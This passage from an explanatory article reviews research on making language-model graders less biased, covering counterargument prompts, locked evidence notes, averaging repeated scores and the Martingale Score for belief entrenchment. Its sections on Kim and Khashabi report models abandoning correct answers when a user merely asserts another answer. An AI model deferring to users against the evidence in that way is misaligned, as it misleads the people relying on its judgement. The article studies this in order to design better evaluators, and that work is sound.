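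Self-critique may instead help because the grader spends longer on the question. The first verdict came without a written explanation, while the critique compared the answers step by step. A researcher could test this by adding a fresh call in which the grader writes an equally long comparison without seeing its first verdict or any mention of bias. If that call corrected as many wrong verdicts and changed as few right ones to wrong, reviewing the first verdict would have added nothing.

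## Putting counterarguments to a grader

A counterargument prompt, unlike a reconsideration prompt, has the grader produce or weigh reasons against a verdict. The method worked on people, but most tests on language models are indirect. These tests suggest that its effect depends heavily on whether the reasons come before or after the first verdict.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies on whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. People in this position tend to find the study that agrees with them more convincing, and to end up with stronger views than they started with. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told a second to be as objective and unbiased as possible. A third group had to ask themselves,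 at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Telling students to be unbiased did little, while having them consider the opposite result largely removed the bias.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to anchors in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. They took an old car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned either a high or a low price, and asked what the car was worth. They asked some of the experts, before they estimated, why the mentioned price might be wrong. Those experts still gave higher estimates after the high price than after the low one, but the gap was smaller than among experts who weren't asked for reasons.

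Selective accessibility predicts this. If a high price makes a mechanic think of the car's good points, asking for reasons the price is too high brings the rust and the mileage back to mind. Telling the mechanic to be fair doesn't, because the mechanic doesn't know which facts are missing.

A second study in the same paper found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive. That suggests the counterarguments offset the anchor's effect rather than prevent it. If so, they would also move an estimate that was already right. Suppose a grader is given an earlier score of 2.0 and has to explain why it may be too low. It will list the draft's merits, which should help if the draft deserves a 4. But a draft that deserves a 2 has some merits too, and the grader will list them just as readily, which could push the score too high.

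### Tests on language models

To test counterarguments directly, researchers could show graders a randomly chosen earlier score, ask some of them for reasons against it, and compare both groups' scores with those of graders that saw no earlier score. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard the earlier score, which is closer to telling people to be unbiased than to asking them for counterarguments. GPT-4.1 still lowered its score by almost half a point.

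*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) was an early attempt to borrow such remedies from work with people. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as graders, using two instructions that researchers had given to paid online annotators. One named a bias and told the model to be aware of it. The other told the model to answer as most people would. Neither asked for counterarguments, and anchoring was not among the six biases tested.

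The closest of the six was the bandwagon effect. The grader compared two answers after reading a statement such as "80% of people believe that System Star is better", then compared them again with the statement favouring the other answer. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader followed the statement both times. A grader that chose at random would score 0.25.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
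|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.524 | 0.214 |
| Gives reasons before the verdict | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| Names the bias | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Answers as most people would | 0.955 | 0.255 |

Naming the bias helped most, but GPT-4 still followed the invented majority in about one pair in seven. The 0.955 overstates the problem, because a model asked to predict the majority's answer has good reason to use a statement about what the majority thinks. Asking for reasons before the verdict helped both models, but this was not a counterargument prompt, since the reasons could support either answer. Both models are also very old now.

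The closest result on anchoring itself comes from estimation questions. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), models had to restate the anchor before answering, and anchoring fell on all five items. But it rose for one model, DeepSeek-V3, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. Even if restating the anchor did nothing, five independent items would all move in the same direction about one time in 16. The result is also only indirect evidence about counterarguments, because restating an anchor doesn't give the model an argument against it.

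### A rebuttal or a comparison

The evidence is better on how models respond to an opposing argument written by someone else. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave models the same argument in two settings. In one, it came from a user who disagreed with the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers together and chose the more accurate one.

The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, not on grading tasks. Each model first answered with a written chain of thought. For each model, the researchers then collected questions that another model had answered differently, and used that other model's reasoning as the challenge. If the first answer was wrong, they picked a challenger that was right, so every pair contained exactly one right answer. The model's own answer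 was right in about half of the pairs.

In the rebuttal setting, the user gave the model the challenger's full reasoning and asked it to consider that reasoning along with its own earlier analysis. The table shows how often each model adopted the other answer.

| Model | User's rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
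| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models yielded to the user more often, though the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o mini yielded to the user less often. The three Llama models account for much of the average difference, so a developer can't assume a particular grader will behave like the average.

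The direction of this effect is a little surprising, since models tend to stick to an answer that the conversation shows as their own. The rebuttal setting showed the answer that way, yet most models abandoned it more often. Deference to the user seems to have influenced them more than their first answer did, much as Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

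Changing an answer after a user objects is a fault only when the first answer was right. Kim and Khashabi therefore counted right and wrong first answers separately, and also varied how the user objected. The figures below are averages over the eight models.

| How the other answer arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
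| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Rebuttal with the answer alone | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A short objection to one step | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The gap between the two columns was widest in the side-by-side comparison, at about 25 percentage points. It was about 21 points for the full rebuttal and 17 for the flat assertion that the answer should be C. That assertion contained no reasoning, but the models gave way to it 84.5% of the time overall, compared with 24.1% when the researchers put a bare answer in a formal request to assess it. A model may take "the answer should be C" as a statement of the official answer, which would make agreement more reasonable, but that agreement would still not be a judgement on the evidence.

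The quality of an argument did have some effect on whether models accepted it. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning on both sides in 319 of the full-rebuttal cases, on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original argument when the model accepted it, and 2.58 points lower when the model rejected it. But the differences varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points, so models often accepted the weaker argument.

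At these rates, challenging every verdict is also risky. By the earlier formula for review, a grader that is right 80% of the time would fall to 0.80 × 0.548 + 0.20 × 0.664, or about 57% accuracy, if it faced a full rebuttal to every verdict. If it saw the two answers side by side instead, its accuracy would fall to about 66%. The comparison would improve only a grader that started below about 64% accuracy, and the rebuttal only one that started below about 60%.

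Real graders could do better or worse, because Kim and Khashabi selected questions on which models disagreed, which are probably harder than average. Their challenges were also honest attempts to answer the question, whereas a counterargument written on request may be weaker because its writer has to oppose the verdict even when it is plainly right. It would be safer to use counterarguments only on verdicts that another grader or a reviewer has disputed.

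Kim and Khashabi suggest that someone who wants to correct a model should start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task. For a disputed grade, a fresh call could contain the work, the rubric and a case for each verdict, with both cases written in the same tone and at about the same length. The call shouldn't reveal which case came from the grader and which from the user. Presenting two cases together brings back position bias, so the developer should run the comparison in both orders.

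### Verdicts that go against the list

A developer could avoid the argument with a user by having the grader write down both sides itself. This helps only if the verdict reflects what the grader has written. Xu (2026) tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* using fact-checking, where a judge reads a claim and evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient.

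One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models read both parts and returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was also an option.

Xu used 150 claims that a public fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges received evidence that human annotators had already gathered, so they could not miss the other side through a poor search. The prompt also steered them towards the right label, with an explanation of when to use "conflicting", three worked examples, and an instruction not to reduce a conflicting case to "refutes". Even so, four newer models picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels,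 this rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%.

In another version, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. The table shows the number of conflicting claims on which each judge picked a side. The last column shows how many of those verdicts went against at least one item on the judge's list.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | After listing | Of these, against its own list |
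|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence reduced one-sided verdicts in three of the four judges. But part of the improvement came with a new error, as the judges also began to call evidence conflicting when it was all on one side. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a side, they had usually written down evidence against it. The median number of opposing items in those cases was two.

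A separate test suggests that two of the judges could detect the conflict. In a fresh call with no mention of a verdict, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where they had rightly picked a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models often failed to report a conflict even where their verdict had been "conflicting", so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

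Not every such verdict was necessarily wrong. A judge that lists two weak points for a claim and five strong ones against it may be right to say "refutes", just as a grader can list three small faults in an essay and still be right to give it a 4. The count of errors depends on the dataset's labels. The dataset's annotators agreed fairly well overall, but its creators did not report agreement separately for the "conflicting" label, and Xu did not complete a planned human check. The lists do show that writing down a counterargument doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict.

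Xu also looked at the probabilities gpt-oss-120b assigned to the verdict word. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, and by the time the model reached the verdict, the word it chose had a median probability of 1.000. On all 57 conflicting claims where it picked a side in that run, "conflicting" was not among its 20 most likely next tokens. The model had already reached its conclusion in the reasoning. A counterargument that arrives before then can still affect how the model reaches that conclusion, instead of having to overturn one it has already written.

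### Fixing the evidence first

If a grader can write a fair list and then ignore it, one answer is to make the list binding. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with a method they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge compares two summaries in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with quotations, and gives no verdict.
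2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on the four criteria, using only the notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It combines the scores into a verdict and a justification that has to refer to the notes.

Most of their tests used two paraphrases of the same summary by the same model, so there was little real difference between them. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program. The judge first gave its verdict with the labels swapped. The researchers then revealed the true labels and recorded how often the verdict changed.

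| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first, notes not fixed | Notes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

A source label, like an earlier score, is outside information that can sway the verdict. Working through the criteria first made almost no difference to how often the judges changed their verdicts. In a different test, it made them easier to sway. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, that summary gained 4 to 11 percentage points with a direct verdict, 9 to 14 when the judge worked through the criteria first, and at most 2 with fixed notes.

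On equivalent summaries with no labels, judges using fixed notes declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will also have few verdicts to change. Ties can't be the only reason for the stability, because judges that worked through the criteria without fixing their notes declared ties on 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal. Tapwal and colleagues gave no margins of error, and all five judges were small, old models.

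A more basic problem is that a stable verdict can be wrong. If the notes leave out the most important difference between two texts, the method will preserve that mistake. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect with stronger graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 1,500 pairs of answers with human preferences. In the locked version, one call listed the strengths and errors of both answers without choosing between them. A second call gave the verdict from that list, without seeing the answers or the question. The table shows agreement with the human preferences.

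| Procedure | Calls | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Evidence and verdict in one reply | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from locked evidence only | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Each answer assessed separately, then compared | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for evidence did no harm as long as the grader could still see the answers. Locking the evidence and removing the answers lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, both well outside the margin of error. It also made the graders more sensitive to the order of the answers. When the answers swapped places, Claude changed its verdict in 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% with the ordinary comparison, and GPT-5 in 15.9%, up from 8.3%. With Claude, the locked version used more than twice as many output tokens as the one-reply version.

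The likely reason is that the notes lost information. In a further check, a model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given for their preferences. Claude identified the deciding criterion in 72.1% of cases when it gave evidence and verdict in one reply, and in 65.2% when it worked from locked notes. But the locked version added a call, froze the notes, separated the evidence from the verdict and removed the answers, and Singh did not test these changes separately.

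The two papers are compatible because one measured whether a misleading cue could change the verdict and the other measured agreement with people. Notes that leave out a label may also leave out useful details. When the answers really differ and the grader is stronger, losing detail is probably the bigger worry. Singh recommends giving the final call both the notes and the original answers so that it can fill in whatever the notes left out, but the experiment had no two-call version that did this.

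### Before or after the first verdict

Arguments written before the first verdict have two advantages. First, the grader has no verdict to defend and has not been told it is wrong. Second, the prompt can cover both sides equally. After a verdict, a prompt for counterarguments covers only one side, so it pushes the score away from the first verdict whether or not that verdict was right.

Asking for arguments before a verdict in a single reply does little to ensure that the grader works in that order. As Singh points out, a model that reasons before it replies may have chosen a verdict before it writes any visible evidence. Separate calls give the developer more control. The first call can include the work, the rubric and an instruction to collect evidence for both a high and a low score without giving a score. The second can include the work, the rubric and the notes from the first. Both calls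 have to leave out any earlier score, because a grader that sees a 2.0 while taking notes may collect mostly faults, and the notes would then carry the anchor into the second call.

Sometimes a counterargument can only come after the grader has given a verdict, for example when a student appeals a grade. The earlier verdict and the objection then push the grader in opposite directions, and Kumaran and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show that the two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

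If the appeal contains a new fact, the developer can present that fact as evidence rather than as a reply to the grader. For example, a student might point out that a date the grader marked as wrong is correct in the assigned textbook. The developer can then make a fresh call with the essay, the rubric and the relevant textbook page, leaving out the old grade and the complaint. If the appeal says only that the grade should have been higher, it contains no evidence to add, and Kim and Khashabi's experiments give good reason to keep it from the grader.

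## Collecting several estimates instead of one

A developer can keep a grader's first score, collect more and average them all. This differs from reviews and counterarguments, which are meant to replace the first verdict with a better one. Averaging makes people's estimates somewhat more accurate, even when every estimate comes from the same person. How much it helps a grader depends on how the developer collects the scores.

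### Two estimates from one person

*Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler, 2008) found that the average of two guesses by the same person tends to be more accurate than either guess. Waiting before asking again increased the benefit, presumably because people had forgotten some of what led them to their first answer.

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) explains the effect by dividing an estimate's error into random and systematic parts. Averaging cancels some of the random part, and it works best when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose a draft deserves a 3.0 and a grader gives it 3.4 and then 2.8. The average is 3.1, which is closer than either score. If the second score is 3.2 instead, the average is 3.3, which is no better on average than picking one of the two scores at random.

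A second estimate can be quite inaccurate and still help. If the first estimate is too high by e, the average of the two is closer to the correct score whenever the second is between e too high and 3e too low. For example, if the correct score is 3.0 and the first estimate is 3.4, averaging in any second estimate between 1.8 and 3.4 would improve the result.

However, people who answer again straight away tend to rely on the same facts and make the same mistakes. Herzog and Hertwig therefore asked for a second estimate based on different assumptions. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then simply estimated again. The other half had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

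Averaging a student's two estimates improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when students repeated the task and by 4.1 points when they questioned their assumptions. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date in 7.9% and 13.6% of cases, respectively. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points. About a quarter of the students who questioned their assumptions ended up less accurate.

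The instructions resemble a counterargument prompt, but the result is the average of the first and second estimates. If the counterarguments push the second estimate too far, only half of that excess carries into the result.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* disputes that the special instructions helped. Herzog and Hertwig measured each student's gain as the median over all 40 questions. Repeating an answer produces no gain on that question, so a student who repeats most answers has a median gain of zero, however much their other answers improve. According to the critique, the difference between the groups disappears with measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. The evidence for averaging is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of asking for the second estimate.

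### How much noise averaging removes

If a grader scores the same text many times, the scores vary around some long-run average. Call the variance of a single score s², and the correlation between any two scores r. The average of n scores then has this variance:

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the scores, which is the total of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides that variance by n².

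Averaging five scores with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of the variance of a single score, so the standard deviation falls by only about 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, 36% of the variance remains and the standard deviation falls by 40%. Extra scores can't reduce the variance below the correlation times the variance of a single score, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand scores would leave about 80% of the variance.

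Five fresh calls with the same prompt can't influence each other. As long as the model doesn't change between calls, the correlation r between their estimates should be close to zero, and averaging them should cut the variance to a fifth of a single estimate's. When the model gives five estimates in one reply, it writes each later estimate with the earlier ones in its context. If it stays close to its first number, r is high and the other four estimates add little information.

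The model may also spread its estimates around a figure it was already likely to give. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one estimate, it answered 2%. Asked for five with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. These estimates look like a range around 2%, and they don't show how much the answer would vary between fresh calls.

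Averaging also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If a grader marks a certain kind of essay half a point too low, the average of its scores will be too low by the same amount. The same applies to an anchor that appears in every prompt, which is why the shifts Kapetanovic and colleagues measured remained after averaging over 100 or more scores per text. Averaging five fresh calls that all contain the old score only gives a more precise estimate of the anchored judgement.

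### Five estimates in one reply

An-Sheng Jhang, who wrote the multi-estimate paper in November 2026, tested whether asking for five weighted estimates reduces bias. None of the tasks was grading. The main experiments covered five biases:

- Anchoring, with 50 questions about quantities.
- Hindsight, with 90 situations that tested whether learning an outcome changed the model's estimate of how likely it had seemed beforehand.
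- Neglect of base rates, with 40 problems about interpreting a positive test result when the condition is more or less common.
- The conjunction error, with 35 items that tested whether the model rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone.
- Preference for the status quo or a default, with 32 everyday decisions.

The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini tested at both low and high reasoning effort. Three of them are among the newest models tested for anchoring.

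In the anchoring questions, the anchor was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt described it as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable reference source. The experiments on graders did not include this comparison.

Jhang calculated the anchoring index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, and 0 again means no effect. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 110 with the high anchor and 100 with the low one would then give an index of about 0.12.

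| Model | Random anchor, one estimate | Random anchor, five | "Reliable" anchor, one estimate | "Reliable" anchor, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

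When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude each gave a single estimate, random anchors had no effect, but anchors described as reliable moved the estimates nearly halfway toward them. Because the effect depended on the anchor's source, it looks more like weighing evidence than like the bias in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where a random number swayed people's estimates.

Collecting five estimates instead of one had no consistent effect on anchoring to random numbers. The index fell sharply in Qwen3 and rose in gpt-oss, but both changes were well within the margin of error. Jhang formally tested the change only for Claude and found no significant difference. With the "reliable" anchor, the index rose in every row, though the margin of error excluded zero in only three. Those anchors were all wrong, so following them more closely made the answers less accurate.

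The newer models showed little anchoring for the method to remove, probably because they had already learned many of the answers. In a preliminary test without anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol gave correct answers for 80% of the quantities, Claude for 70% and Qwen3 for only 15%. A grader can't have learned the correct score for a new essay, so a random anchor may affect it more than these results suggest.

### When extra estimates did harm

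Before running the main tests, Jhang set a threshold for how large an effect had to be to matter. Only one effect clearly exceeded that threshold, and it was harmful. In that test, the prompt revealed that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for that test and for the base-rate problems.

| Model | Known outcome, one estimate | Known outcome, five | Base rates, one estimate | Base rates, five |
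|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 6.2 | 8.7 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 24.3 | 25.7 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2 | 17.9 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.0 | 25.1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The increase for gpt-oss was the one that exceeded the threshold. Qwen3's increase was larger, but Jhang included that model only for description. Claude's error fell, though it was large to begin with.

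Part of the harm may arise because no estimate can be higher than 100%. If the right answer is 100%, any spread among the five estimates pulls their average down. Rubrics also have a maximum, so a grader that has to give five different scores to an essay worth 5 out of 5 will average less than 5.

The base-rate problems have exact answers that a model can calculate. GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the correct answer and gave it for all five estimates. Claude also gave the correct answer when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave estimates spread around the correct answer, and their weighted average was off by about one point.

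Collecting five estimates instead of one had mixed effects on hindsight bias. When told to set the outcome aside, gpt-oss barely shifted with one estimate but shifted 6.2 points towards the known outcome with five. Gemini at high effort overcorrected by 4.0 points with one estimate and was 0.5 points off with five. Five estimates produced no confirmed change in the conjunction error or in preferences for the status quo and defaults.

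A follow-up on four other configurations, including Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, helps explain the harm. On base-rate problems, the average error was 5.05 points with one estimate, 7.75 with several and 10.51 with several weighted ones. Averaging the weighted estimates without their weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights must have changed the estimates themselves. Prompting the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.76 points.

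Jhang also compared a single reply with separate calls, but for three mutually exclusive options rather than repeated estimates of one quantity. After the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 100%, the error was 0.44 points lower with separate calls, a difference within the margin of error. A direct test on grading would be needed to find out whether five scores of an essay from separate calls are better than five scores in one reply.

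### Ten scores from GPT-4

Stureborg and colleagues did test repeated scoring on a grader, though the grader was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They compared a single score for each summary with the average of ten scores. The table shows each method's agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau and averaged over the four qualities.

| Scale | Single score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
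| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Averaging helped on the 5-point scale and hurt on the 10-point scale. But the single scores were generated at a temperature of 0 and the ten scores at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of averaging from that of temperature, and Stureborg and colleagues suggest that temperature may explain the declines.

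The gain on the 5-point scale may also come mostly from breaking ties rather than from reducing noise. A single score can take only five values, so many summaries tie, while the average of ten scores can take 41. Switching to a 10-point scale, with one score per summary, raised agreement further, to 0.428.

In tests on GPT-3.5 that averaged ten scores, graders that used chain of thought, reasoning before they scored, did better as the temperature rose to about 0.5, while graders without it did best at low temperatures. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that more varied reasoning makes the errors less correlated, which lets averaging remove more noise. Even so, a single score at temperature 0 without chain of thought was better than the best average with it.

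GPT-4 agreed with itself less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587) than different human annotators agreed with each other (0.659). A lower temperature would probably make GPT-4 more consistent, but it could just be repeating the same mistakes.

To test whether averaging is worthwhile, a developer can score a sample with known human ratings several times in fresh calls, then check whether the averages are closer to those ratings than single scores taken at the same temperature. Changing the prompt between calls, or using a second model, might also reduce errors that repeated calls share. The gain from averaging with another student's estimate makes a second model worth testing, although two models trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes.

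## Measuring whether a change of view was predictable from the first view

When a grader changes its view after thinking for longer, it is hard to know whether the extra thought justified the change, especially if nobody knows the correct score. But an ideal reasoner's first view would not predict how its view later changes, so researchers can look at many changes and check whether the first view predicted them.

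### The martingale property

Suppose a grader gives a 60% probability that an essay should pass, and is about to check the essay's main citation. It gives a 75% probability that the citation is genuine, and finding that it is would raise the grader's estimate for the essay to 70%. Finding that the citation is fake must then lower the estimate to 30%, so that the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes equals the current estimate: 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. If that average were 65%, the grader's current estimate should already be 65%.

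In symbols, for every first belief p:

E[change | first belief = p] = 0

Here E means the average over everything the reasoner thinks might happen. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The direction of a change can still be predictable, though people often summarise the rule as saying it can't be. In the example, the grader's belief will probably rise. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a likely small move in one direction has to balance an unlikely large move in the other.

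An essay also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation with witch trials. If the accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. An accuser who would become more certain of her guilt either way has learned nothing from seeing whether she fled.

### The slope

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They recorded a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line that predicts the change from the first belief. The Martingale Score is the slope of that line, calculated by least squares:

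score = Σ(change − mean change)(first belief − mean first belief) ÷ Σ(first belief − mean first belief)²

Suppose a model's beliefs that three papers will be accepted start at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 and end at 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, 0 and +0.06. The top of the fraction is 0.018 + 0 + 0.018 = 0.036, the bottom is 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the score is 0.2. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move towards each other.

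An ideal reasoner has an expected score of zero, but a flawed one can also score zero. If a model raised every belief by 0.05, its changes would be perfectly predictable, but the line would be flat, so it would score zero. A model that always repeats its first belief also scores zero.

A model can get a positive score without ignoring evidence. It might start out too cautious, giving a probability of 60% when the evidence it already has supports 80%, and become more confident as it works through that evidence. Its changes would be predictable and so violate the martingale property, but its final beliefs would be better than its first ones.

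### Forecasts, opinions and paper decisions

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. All are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The questions came from three areas:

- Forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict future events.
- Contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post views they hold and invite others to argue against them.
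- Decisions on whether to accept papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

The models either reasoned in a chain of thought or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. They did this with no system prompt (a general instruction placed before the task), with a prompt to argue only for their existing belief, and with a prompt to consider that they might be wrong and be wary of reinforcing what they already believed.

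With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, area and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. The two higher figures are probably more relevant to grading, which usually involves judgement as well as facts.

The models received no new evidence while they reasoned. A perfect reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion from its information, so thinking would not change its beliefs. He et al. apply the property to reasoners that do learn by thinking, but that should still be unable to predict how thinking will change their beliefs on average.

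### The paper decisions

The paper decisions are the closest of the three to grading. The model acted as an area chair, the senior reviewer who accepts or rejects a paper after reading other reviewers' reports. It received information about the submission, including the abstract and the reviews. Unlike most graders, it judged the work largely through other people's opinions.

The table shows the Martingale Scores. "Hold" is the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, and "critical" is the critical-thinking prompt.

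| Model | Chain of thought, no prompt | Chain of thought, critical | Chain of thought, hold | Debate, no prompt | Debate, critical | Debate, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.073 | 0.103 | −0.086 | 0.189 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.103 | 0.087 | −0.149 | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.065 |
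| Llama 4 Scout | 0.089 | 0.103 | −0.025 | 0.117 | 0.173 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.252 | 0.172 |

These scores are per reasoning step, so they look smaller than the effect of a whole chain of thought. If two papers have first beliefs of 0.40 and 0.60, a score of 0.086 means that the gap of 0.20 grows to about 0.217 after one step. If every step widened the gap by the same proportion, it would be about 0.30 after five steps. The growth must eventually slow because beliefs cannot go below 0 or above 1.

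Chain of thought's only three negative scores are in this table, and all came from the prompt to hold on to the existing belief. This is the opposite of what that prompt should do, and He and colleagues do not explain it. The reason may be that the models argued in the same direction for most papers. Suppose a model argues for acceptance every time, and every belief ends at 0.90. A paper that started at 0.30 rises by 0.60 and one that started at 0.80 rises by only 0.10, so the slope is negative even though the reasoning was completely one-sided. A grader that is too lenient could produce the same pattern.

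Debate did not help on the paper decisions, where all 18 debate scores were positive, with an average of 0.143. He et al. conclude from all three areas together that debate reduces entrenchment, and in forecasting 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none significantly. These results are hard to compare directly with chain of thought, because one turn of a debate may contain much more argument than one paragraph of reasoning. Still, a developer who has a grader argue with itself about a piece of work can't assume that the debate will make its changes of view less predictable.

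### Telling a model to think critically

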